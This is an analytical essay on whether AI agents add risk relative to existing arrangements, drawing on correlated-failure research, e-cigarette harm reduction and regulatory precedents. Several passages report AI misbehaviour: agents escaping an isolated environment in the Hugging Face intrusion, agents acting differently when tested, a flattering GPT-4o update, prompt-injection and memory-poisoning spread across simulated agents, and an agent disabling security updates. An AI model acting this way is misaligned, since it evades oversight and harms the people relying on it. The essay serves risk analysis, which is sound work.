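AI both replaces existing work and adds new work. A July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, reported in Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), found that for 20% of them, AI now does all or almost all of some task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. An earlier survey, reported in Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), asked people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. AI had replaced some existing tasks for 27% of them and created new ones for 21%, and nearly half of the people with new tasks hadn't handed over any old ones. These figures are shares of people, so they don't show how much the amount of work grew.

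Figures from AI companies come closer, though they describe unusually keen users. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. By that estimate, they did 100 tasks for every 73 they would have done anyway, or 1.37 times as many. Code changes completed per engineer per day rose by 67% when the company adopted its coding agent. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, citing the company's stock market prospectus, that each engineer contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

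| Measure of use | Growth | Total risk if the agent halves the risk per unit | Cut in risk per unit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of extra work | 1.37 times | 0.7 times | 27% |
| Completed code changes | 1.67 times | 0.8 times | 40% |
| The invented example above | 5 times | 2.5 times | 80% |
| Daily volume of code | 45 times | 22.5 times | 98% |

The substitution premise is false in every row, but total risk still falls in the top two because the agent is safe enough to offset the extra use. The bottom row probably overstates the total risk, since a change with ten times as much code needn't carry ten times the risk, and the prospectus doesn't define "contribution". The staff estimates probably understate it, because they date from August 2025, when agents were much less capable and people delegated less to them.

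The extra tasks may also be more or less risky than the old ones. Anthropic's staff mentioned dashboards and documentation, where a mistake rarely matters much. But they also took on work outside their expertise, where they are less likely to spot a mistake. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific work concerned an occupation other than the user's. A salesperson who now checks contracts with an AI model instead of sending them to a lawyer has lost a reviewer who might have caught the model's errors.

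### The dispute over e-cigarettes

Public health researchers have argued for years about products that are safer than the ones they replace but may attract new users. An e-cigarette is much less harmful than a cigarette, so a smoker who switches completely benefits a lot, but someone who would never have smoked takes on a new risk by vaping. *The Case in Favor of E-Cigarettes for Tobacco Harm Reduction* concedes that such products count as very low risk "only in comparison to cigarettes".

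*Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers*, which defends switching, gives a simple formula for the point at which new users cancel the gain. If the new product carries a fraction x of the risk of smoking, each smoker who switches removes 1 − x and each new user adds x. It therefore takes

(1 − x) / x

new users to offset one switcher. At x = 0.01, the estimate it uses for low-risk products, that is 99 new users. At x = 0.05 it is 19. For snus, a tobacco product that people put under the lip, *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a model in which 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take it up to offset one smoker who switched.

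For the agent that halves the risk per task, x is 0.5 and the formula gives 1, so one new task cancels the gain from one replaced task. The owner who delegates five times as much adds four new tasks for each one replaced, so total risk rises. Defenders of e-cigarettes can accept many new users because they claim such a large difference in risk. If someone shows only that an agent is somewhat safer than an assistant, much less new use is enough to cancel the gain.

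Early figures on new users can also mislead. According to *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction*, only 1.2% to 2.3% of American adults who had never smoked had tried an e-cigarette in surveys from 2010 to 2013, so the growth in use came from smokers and ex-smokers. Teenagers then took up e-cigarettes. In the US government's youth survey, 27.5% of high school students had used one in the past month in 2019, and 7.8% had in 2024. Some of those teenagers would otherwise have smoked, so not all of them count as new users, and nobody knows exactly how many to exclude. The same uncertainty applies when an agent does a task that its owner might eventually have done without it.

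### Ten thousand copies of one model

The tobacco calculation can add up the risk to each user because one smoker's heart attack doesn't make a stranger's more likely that year, whereas agents can fail together.

If 10,000 human assistants each have a 1% chance of making a serious error in a year, and their errors are independent, they will make about 100 errors a year, give or take 10. The chance of more than 150 is about one in a million. If they are replaced by 10,000 copies of one model, with a 1% chance each year of an error that all the copies share, the average is still 100 errors a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no errors, and in the other there are 10,000.

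Both cases are extremes. Human assistants fall for the same scams: nearly a third of the hospital staff clicked on one fake email about holiday policy. Copies of a model read different mailboxes, so most of their mistakes stay separate. They need a common trigger to fail together, such as an instruction planted in a newsletter they all receive, or a new version of the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within about a week.

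A small amount of correlation is enough to matter. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the variance of the average over N agents as

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between two of them. Adding agents shrinks the left-hand term towards zero and leaves ρσ² untouched. With ρ at just 0.01, the 10,000 assistants would make 100 errors a year give or take 100, instead of give or take 10.

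*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the reserve a company would need to cover financial losses from its AI agents at the 99% level. A company running one agent would need $2,245. With 256 independent agents, it would need only $153 per agent, because losses from one rarely coincide with losses from another. If all 256 shared a base model, it would need $782 per agent.

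### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many people or companies relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop that a single disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shared failure. If every employer ranks applicants with the same program, a good applicant it underrates can be rejected by all of them, but she would have several chances if each employer judged her separately. Employers as a group can therefore hire worse people even when the program is more accurate than any one of them.

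Other researchers think the danger is smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a program shared by everyone could combine many algorithms and might do better than separate judgements because it pools more information.

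I find these replies fairly convincing about average hiring quality, but they don't address a year in which everything fails at once. And combining algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes.

### How far different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been picking wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

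Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a question with one tempting wrong answer will fool people in the same way too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for tempting answers and still found that pairs among 38 models shared more mistakes than chance would produce. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least in common, so a company could reduce shared failures by choosing a second model that writes differently from its first.

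*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o and two other models of about the same age forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because an upset surprises every sensible forecaster in the same direction. The human figures also come from other studies with other questions, but the gap is still large.

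Asking several models and taking a vote may achieve little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

More capable models may not solve this. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading decisions and found that more capable pairs made more similar decisions, even after accounting for sensible responses to the price. They estimated that mixing any number of these models would remove only about half of one model's variance.

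They also simulated a market, where the agents' similarity helped at first. As they replaced more of the random traders with AI agents, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. Then they gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. Testing one agent on accurate information would not have revealed this problem.

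None of these studies involved email agents, and choosing a wrong answer in a test is very different from deleting a contract. They are better evidence that different brands' errors aren't independent than of how often agents would fail together.

### Ordinary software fails all at once too

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

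No AI agent caused the simultaneous failure of these 8.5 million computers, and no agent failure so far has come close to it. A baseline of ordinary software should therefore include simultaneous failures. An agent might be easier to repair, since its maker can restore the previous model on its own servers without anyone visiting each computer.

A population of agents adds the risk of failures that nobody notices. A crashed computer is hard to miss, which is partly why CrowdStrike acted so quickly. If an update made 10,000 email agents treat insurance renewals as advertising, each owner would see a tidy inbox. The agents could keep deleting renewals for weeks, and the maker couldn't restore permanently deleted messages or lapsed policies.

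An AI agent's failures may also spread from one company's product to another's. The faulty update hit only Windows computers that ran CrowdStrike's software, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and did not affect a hospital that used a different security program. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. They add that most developers keep a rival's model as a backup. This should work well if a provider's servers go down, but less well against a planted instruction that fools both models.

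Agents can also pass faults to one another. Hayum and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers put a malicious message in one agent's memory, and it reached all one million agents after 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations. If the number of affected agents had doubled every round, it would have taken 20. Existing software can spread faults this way too. In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm mailed itself to everyone in its victims' address books. However, each victim had to open the attachment, whereas an email agent reads its mail without being asked. Hayum and colleagues say that real networks are less uniform than the simulated one, and Trout and colleagues know of no such attack on agents that has caused a major loss.

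Finally, agents can cause trouble together even when none of them malfunctions and nobody attacks them. Suppose every patient's agent books three dental appointments and cancels two on the day. One such agent does little harm, but thousands would make the dentist's calendar useless. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of agents shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Only two of the fifteen models tested avoided using them up. Older programs can also react badly to each other, as trading algorithms did in the Flash Crash of 2010, but those programs each did one narrow job, and people are giving agents many.

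### When everyone switches

Expected harm is the same for 100 separate errors a year and for 10,000 simultaneous errors once a century, as long as every error costs the same. But each error usually costs more in a large failure. Suppose a repair service can restore 200 mailboxes a year for $100 each, and an owner who can't get help loses $1,000. If the assistants make errors independently, 100 errors a year cost $10,000 to repair.

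Now suppose the agents are slightly better, with a 0.9% chance of an error instead of 1%. If one owner switches and the rest keep their assistants, her expected loss falls from $1 a year to 90 cents, so she is right to switch. If all 10,000 owners switch to copies of one model that fail together, the bad year costs 200 × $100 + 9,800 × $1,000 = $9.82 million. At a chance of 0.9%, that averages about $88,000 a year, almost nine times the cost of the assistants' errors, even though each agent is 10% less likely to fail.

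They wouldn't learn of the risk from experience, either. Over ten years, the assistants would make about a thousand serious errors, while the copies have a 91% chance of making none, so anyone comparing the two records would choose the copies.

Losses from a catastrophe can rise far more steeply than in this example. A hospital whose scheduling agent fails can borrow staff from its neighbours, unless their agents have failed too. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. Insurers already treat shared failures differently. They limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars, and some exclude large outages at the companies that supply the models.

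Makers can reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike began to do with this type of update after the outage. If 100 of the 10,000 owners get a new model a week before the rest, a fault that shows up within days affects only those 100. But owners might not notice deleted insurance renewals for months, and by then everyone would have the new model.

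## Whether new technology should meet a stricter standard than old

A company that tries each new model on 100 mailbox owners before giving it to everyone is more cautious about the new model than about the old one, even though the old one may be worse. Many laws are similarly stricter about new technologies than old ones. Under the comparison argument, by contrast, a new agent has to meet the same standard as whatever people already use.

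### Rules that burden new risks and spare old ones

The classic case against holding new technology to a stricter standard is Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), which described how differently US agencies handled old and new risks.

An agency usually regulated an old risk by setting a standard. Companies could carry on as before until the agency showed that the risk was significant, and the standard couldn't cost them too much. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust. The agency estimated that 15% of textile workers would still get a lung disease under that limit, but a stricter one would have threatened the industry.

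For a new risk, the agency usually screened products in advance. The company had to prove at its own expense that its product was safe, and the agency could reject it simply because it didn't know enough about it. If the tests for a safe pesticide cost $20 million and the maker expected to earn $19 million from it, farmers would never get it.

Huber thought politicians liked this arrangement because people complain when they lose an old product, but don't know what they are missing when a new one never arrives. He argued that the arrangement could make life more dangerous, since most new products replace old ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) couldn't approve the sweetener aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. The FDA also banned a plastic bottle that leached traces of a carcinogen into the drink, and the law didn't let it consider that exploding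 glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. Congress has since changed some of these laws. In 2016, it required the Environmental Protection Agency to review old chemicals as well as new ones.

An employer can make the same mistake with email agents. Suppose he refuses any agent that ever deletes the wrong message, but has never counted the messages his staff delete by accident. If the agent would lose $25 per mailbox a year and the staff lose $28, refusing it costs him $30,000 a year across 10,000 mailboxes. He probably wouldn't notice, because he would attribute the losses to ordinary phishing and forgetfulness.

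Huber's argument depends on the substitution premise and on his claim that new products are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". He gives good examples, but there are also counterexamples, including an artificial hip described below.

When some critics said that risks can't be measured, Huber replied that regulating them would then be futile. That answers critics who think no risk can be measured, but not those who can measure the old risk and can't yet measure the new one. Others said that rare catastrophes need different treatment from common accidents, and Huber replied that an agency trying to allow for every such difference would be paralysed. But a regulator should allow for this difference with AI agents, because copies of one agent can all fail together.

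### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People may also distrust agents because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. In the other group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

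Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should also consider whether it would be good to decrease it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she believes the present amount is about the best possible. Since few amounts can be the best, she should explain why this one is.

Suppose the mailbox owner thinks it would be bad to automate more of her email. She probably wouldn't want to automate less either, by switching off her spam filter for instance, so she needs to explain why the current amount is best. Bostrom and Ord discuss several kinds of explanation. One is that evolution has already adjusted the amount, as it probably has with the size of the human heart. Email companies have similarly adjusted their filters over decades of complaints. But the best amount can change with circumstances. A taste for sugar helped people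 when food was scarce and harms them now, and the right amount of automation for a crude filter may be too little for a good agent.

She could also point to the trouble of switching, which is a reason for Americans not to adopt the metric system even if they think it is better. Bostrom and Ord answer this with a second test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent therapy to offset it. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, which suggests that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

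In an email version of the story, scams get worse, an office adopts agents to cope, and then the scams die down. If the office would keep its agents, perhaps it should have adopted them in the first place. But by then it has several years of experience with them that it lacked at the start. Its willingness to keep them may reflect what it has learned, and doesn't show that its earlier caution was a bias.

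Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to include the best one. Going from a spam filter to an agent that answers messages, deletes them and makes payments is a large change, so the owner would learn more by applying the test to one permission at a time.

### Unknown failures and the way back

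In the 1930s, manufacturers began replacing the toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). A comparison at the time would have favoured CFCs, because they didn't poison people or catch fire. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Countries agreed to phase them out from 1987, but scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

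This is a strong example for people who want new technology to meet a stricter standard. The comparison was right about every property people thought to check, but it missed the damage to the ozone layer. A stricter test before approval might not have helped much, since nobody knew to test for that damage. Unknown failures are a better argument for introducing a technology gradually, monitoring its effects and being able to withdraw it than for stricter testing.

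The value of being able to stop using an agent can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner would lose $28 a year without the agent. With it, she would lose either $5 or $45 a year, with equal probability, for an average of $25. She would know which after one year of use.

| Choice | First year | Each later year | Average total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
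| Never adopt the agent | $28 | $28 | $280 |
| Adopt it with no way back | $25 | $25 | $250 |
| Wait a year while others try it, then decide | $28 | $16.50 | $176.50 |
| Adopt it and switch back if it is bad | $25 | $16.50 | $173.50 |

The $16.50 is the average of $5, if the agent turns out well and she keeps it, and $28, if it turns out badly and she doesn't. Uncertainty is a reason to try the agent if she can switch back. If she can't, she saves $73.50 on average by waiting, even though the agent is better on average than her present arrangement. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, but it often does when switching back is difficult.

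A stricter standard makes more sense for agents that are hard to remove or can do irreversible things than for new agents in general. A single owner can usually disconnect an agent in minutes, but an office that has dismissed its clerks and forgotten the old procedure may need a year to manage without one. Some harm, such as a leaked medical record, is permanent however quickly the agent is removed. Waiting to adopt new agents also produces no evidence about them unless someone uses them in the meantime.

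### Whether fear of the unfamiliar is an error

Ordinary people and experts often rank risks very differently. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, but ordinary people's rankings depended on many other factors.

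Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained much of the variation. One, which he called "dread risk", covers hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once, or that harm some people while others benefit. The other, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects.

These reactions can lead to harmful choices. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's nuclear phase-out had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because fossil fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Huber also described how strict rules can increase public fear, as people infer from them that the product must be dangerous and demand stricter rules.

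But Slovic thought that ordinary people's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts left out. Deaths per year are a poor measure of a hazard that kills nobody in most years and thousands in one. They also don't show whether the people at risk agreed to the risk or gain anything from it, a question that also arises for the colleague whose salary is mentioned in somebody else's mailbox.

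We can also learn more from an accident in an unfamiliar system. Slovic noted that a small accident in a little-understood system can alarm people more than a large train crash, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. This can be reasonable. Suppose email clients have leaked data 100 times in 1,000 years of combined use, and a new agent has leaked once in 10. Both rates are 0.1 a year. If each has one leak in its next year of use, the estimated rate for email clients stays at about 0.1 (101/1,001), but the agent's nearly doubles to about 0.18 (2/11). A year without a leak would also change the agent's estimate more, lowering it to about 0.09, but would attract less attention.

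So these reactions are somewhat informative, mainly about catastrophes, consent and thin evidence, but they are poor guides to the size of a risk. People may also react too weakly to email agents, which are new but not very frightening. An agent that quietly deletes insurance renewal notices has several features of Slovic's unknown risks, yet it may not alarm anyone.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

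Some regulators compare new products with old ones, much as Huber wanted. Since 1976, US law has let companies sell many medical devices without full proof of safety if they are "substantially equivalent" to devices already legally on the market. This is the 510(k) process, named after a section of the law, and the older device is called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

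The predicate, the older device a new one is compared with, may itself have reached the market through comparison with a still older device. The chain can go back to devices sold before the law took effect, many of which nobody ever had to prove safe. As with the moving baselines among AI models, small differences can add up along the chain. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced one artificial hip back through 95 devices over more than five decades. The chain included metal hips that surgeons had stopped using. The maker recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

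One hip implant doesn't show that the FDA's 510(k) process as a whole is unsafe, and neither does the best-known statistic about it. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 71% of the devices in the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had gone through 510(k). But the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way and approves only a few dozen new ones after a full review, so the figure would be high even if the process worked well.

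Kadakia and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about predicates. They found that devices were about six times as likely to have a serious recall if their predicates had had one. Some of that difference may exist because some kinds of device are riskier than others, but the finding suggests that a predicate's own record matters. That year, the FDA proposed advising companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

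Although the 510(k) process has a reputation for leniency, an email agent would probably fail it if its maker named an email client as the predicate. Both programs manage email, but the agent's model raises new safety questions, such as whether a stranger's text can direct it and whether it will delete the wrong messages. The maker of a second email agent could more easily name the first as the predicate, which would be a problem if nobody had properly tested the first.

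### Genetically modified food

Food regulators have used the phrase "substantially equivalent" differently. In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended treating a genetically modified food like its conventional counterpart if the two were substantially equivalent. Companies usually compared the two foods' nutrients and known toxins.

In *Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'* (1999), Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer objected that nobody had defined how different a food could be and still count as equivalent, and that chemical similarity did not prove a food was safe. They argued that the concept of substantial equivalence gave companies an excuse to avoid biological and toxicological tests. One of their examples was a soybean designed to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The chemical comparison used beans from plants that had not been sprayed with glyphosate,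 although farmers would spray theirs and glyphosate was known to change the composition of soybeans.

Peter Kearns of the OECD and Paul Mayers of Canada's health ministry replied that substantial equivalence was a way to organise a safety assessment and didn't replace one. Regulators look for differences and then test them. This can work well. In the 1990s a company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed. Tests showed that the new protein caused reactions in people allergic to Brazil nuts, and the company dropped the project.

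Other defenders asked why only genetically modified crops had to pass such tests. Conventional breeders had produced the Lenape potato, which growers gave up around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. The usual test for food additives would also be hard to apply to a staple food. It sets the safe daily amount at a hundredth of the highest dose that doesn't harm animals. Even if rats stayed healthy eating nothing but the new soybean, the test would limit it to 1% of a person's diet.

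In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that the genetically modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. That finding doesn't show that the early comparisons were thorough, because a safe product can pass even a weak test.

The unsprayed soybeans closely parallel Summer Yue's test mailbox, which was probably too small to reveal the problem OpenClaw had with her real one. Like a list of nutrients, a list of permissions is useful for finding differences that need testing, but it doesn't replace the tests.

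### Trains and total risk

The European transport principle that a new system may add no more risk than the state of the art comes from the French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). The rule requires the overall risk of a new transport system to be no higher than that of an equivalent existing one.

The standard applies to risk overall, so engineers can accept a new kind of failure if they make up for it elsewhere. Suppose a metro line with drivers has four deaths a year, three from falls off the platform and one from a driver's mistake. A driverless line with doors along the platform might have 0.5 deaths a year from falls and 1.5 from software faults. It would pass because total deaths would fall from four to two, even though software faults would cause more deaths than drivers' mistakes did.

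GAMAB is the closest of the three rules to a comparison of marginal risk, but it doesn't by itself determine who bears the new risk or how certain the estimate has to be. It is also hard to apply without a suitable existing system to compare with. EU railway rules from 2013 require that system to have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, have functions and interfaces similar to the new system's, and work in similar conditions.

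| Rule | What regulators mainly compare | What they can miss | Similar gap for an email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Intended use and technical features | Whether the predicate was safe | Nobody has measured the email client's losses |
| Substantial equivalence for food | Nutrients and known toxins | Other effects, and changes in real use | The maker tested a small mailbox |
| GAMAB | Overall risk | Who bears it, and how certain the estimate is | Colleagues' data leaks, or all copies fail in one year |

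An email client is a poor reference system for an email agent under the EU's conditions because the client doesn't choose what to send. An owner using the email client is a better reference system, provided somebody has measured how safely the two work together.

### Whether agents inherit risk or create it

In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion article published by TechRadar in October 2026, Cosgrove (2026) argues that the danger comes from the access that agents take over, which amplifies existing risks. Cosgrove is chief marketing officer of Mimecast, an email security company that in August 2026 launched a product for finding and monitoring AI agents (Alspach, *New Mimecast CEO Ranjan Singh*, 2026). The company benefits if customers see agents as an extension of the risks it already handles, but it clearly wants them to do something about agents.

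Mimecast's chief executive, Ranjan Singh, makes the same argument in an interview. *Mimecast CEO* (Jackson, 2026) reports that he ties 90% of risk to users and recommends finding the risky users first, since that also uncovers the agents they use. This is a practical way to start, but the share of risk tied to people today can't show how much risk agents will add as they take over more of the work.

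An agent that can read the salary list has usually inherited that access from its user. *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, calls inherited access one of the biggest risks with agents. Giving staff far more access than they need is a problem whether or not a company uses AI.

However, an agent that makes an existing risk worse still adds risk. If an employee could have leaked a file by hand once in ten years and her agent leaks it once a year, the same kind of leak happens ten times as often. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that one wrong permission may do more damage with an agent than with a traditional automated account, because an agent can work across several systems in one task.

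Mimecast's own material undermines the idea that access alone determines risk. On one page, Mimecast describes two employees who give the same agent the same permissions to the same financial data, and explains that the risks can still differ because the employees do. The model also affects risk, since models with the same tools failed at very different rates in the office test by Bisconti and colleagues. The agent therefore adds risk that doesn't come from any employee. Mimecast accepts this in another paper, *Securing the agentic enterprise*, which describes agents as having people's access rights "but without the judgment".

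Two days before Cosgrove's article, the same website published the opposite view. *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security* (Cooke, 2026) attributes new risks to AI's autonomy. Ziosi and colleagues think the most advanced AI both amplifies existing risks and brings some that are different in kind. NIST's separate category for harm from a model nobody has compromised also suggests that some risks are different in kind.

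In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Kapoor also led the work on the six-step method for marginal risk. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For control, they recommend methods from other fields, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

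A seller who quotes the title "AI as Normal Technology" to argue that agents need no separate treatment has misunderstood it. Normal technologies have many rules of their own. Electricians follow wiring codes, drivers need licences, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Each of these rules addresses a particular way a technology goes wrong.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the old methods will keep working. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents escaped from their isolated environment. People who see a difference in kind between agents and older software can point out that no email client ever tried to escape its environment. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can reply that the agents got out through ordinary software flaws, which engineers can fix as they fix any others. Which side is right depends largely on whether agents find such flaws faster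 than people fix them, and a single incident can't settle that.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six government cyber agencies, two from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, have tried to combine both views in joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends handling agents within existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. The agencies reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on the same hardware and networks as other IT systems and face many of the same threats.

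They also conclude that agents bring risks beyond those of traditional software. Until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In one of their examples, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible switches off security updates because they require restarts.

This combination is reasonably consistent, because a framework sets out what an organisation must do, such as limit access, keep logs and prepare for incidents, but not how much the organisation should trust each program. The agencies keep the same duties but change the assumption about how the program will behave, which makes the duties stricter. For instance, designers should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, because an agent might wrongly judge an action to be harmless. Permissions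 should be checked at every use, because a check made only at the start can be out of date by the time the agent acts.

The guidance states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". The word "can" makes this a correct claim about the worst case, not a claim that access alone determines risk. A separate section on behaviour covers risks that a list of privileges can't predict. These include the possibility that an agent acts differently when it is being tested, so even a good test result may not show how it will behave in use.

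The agencies set a stricter standard for agents than for older software. They advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that rules out the email agent, because almost any mailbox contains something sensitive. Yet nobody advises people to keep sensitive matters out of email programs. The advice is easier to defend for power stations and defence ministries, which are among its main audiences, than for someone who wants help with dental appointments.

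They soften the standard by recommending that organisations introduce agents in stages, starting with little access and adding more as evidence accumulates. This keeps the decision reversible and gives people a chance to discover unknown failures while the damage is small. They also suggest considering other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. This usefully adds to the usual baselines, because the safest way to handle a weekly report that nobody reads may be to stop producing it.

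But the agencies don't tell organisations to measure how badly their present arrangement works. A hospital could follow the guidance, keep its exhausted clerks and never learn that an agent would have lost fewer referrals. The agencies also don't say what evidence would justify dropping the assumption of unexpected behaviour. If Huber was right that caution leads to more caution, a temporary standard with no stated end could last a long time.

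## How to measure the difference

A hospital that wants to know whether an agent would lose fewer referrals than its clerks has to count the referrals each loses and express both counts as rates in the same unit. It also has to decide how large a difference matters and how much evidence is enough.

### What to divide by

Suppose a company splits its mail between clerks and an agent for a year. With these invented results, the clerks make 40 serious mistakes and the agent makes 30:

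| Mistakes per | Clerks | Agent | Who looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 messages (100,000 each) | 4 | 3 | Agent |
| 100 hours of work (5,000 and 250 hours) | 0.8 | 12 | Clerks |
| 10,000 privileged actions (40,000 and 60,000) | 10 | 5 | Agent |
| $1 million of orders ($2 million and $1 million) | 20 | 30 | Clerks |

A privileged action here is one that sends or deletes something. The agent makes half as many mistakes as the clerks per privileged action but fifteen times as many per hour, and both rates are calculated from the same mistake counts.

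The right denominator depends on the decision. The rate per message is the best guide to what would happen if the agent took over, because the company gets the same mail whoever handles it. But the comparison is fair only if both sides got similar messages, and the last row suggests they didn't. The agent's messages brought in half as much money, so the company may have given it the easy ones. Assigning messages at random would prevent this.

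The hourly rate is higher for an agent that works faster, so it's a poor measure of total harm, but a supervisor can use it to estimate how quickly mistakes can pile up before she notices. The rate per privileged action helps the company decide whether to grant a permission, but an agent that takes many harmless and unnecessary actions will look better on it. To separate hijacked choices from the agent's own bad ones, the company needs to measure the first per planted instruction read and the second per unreviewed choice.

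The agent and the baseline also have to be measured in the same unit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives an example in which two human-driven cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles, with a car from outside its fleet, has the same crashed-vehicle rate as the human drivers, but looks twice as bad if its rate is compared with their 0.5. In the American figures for 2022, the national rate is 1.9 per million miles when counting crashes and 3.3 when counting crashed vehicles. A company would make the same mistake if it counted a leak once when a clerk caused it, but once per affected mailbox when an agent did.

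### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Self-driving cars are the most developed precedent for comparing an AI system with people. American regulators have required companies to report their crashes since 2021, but not the miles they drive. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurance industry research institute IIHS, found 89 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved a Waymo car and that a person would probably have reported to the police. Cruise, a competitor, had 50 and Zoox had 10. Nobody outside Zoox can tell whether its lower count means its cars are safer, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

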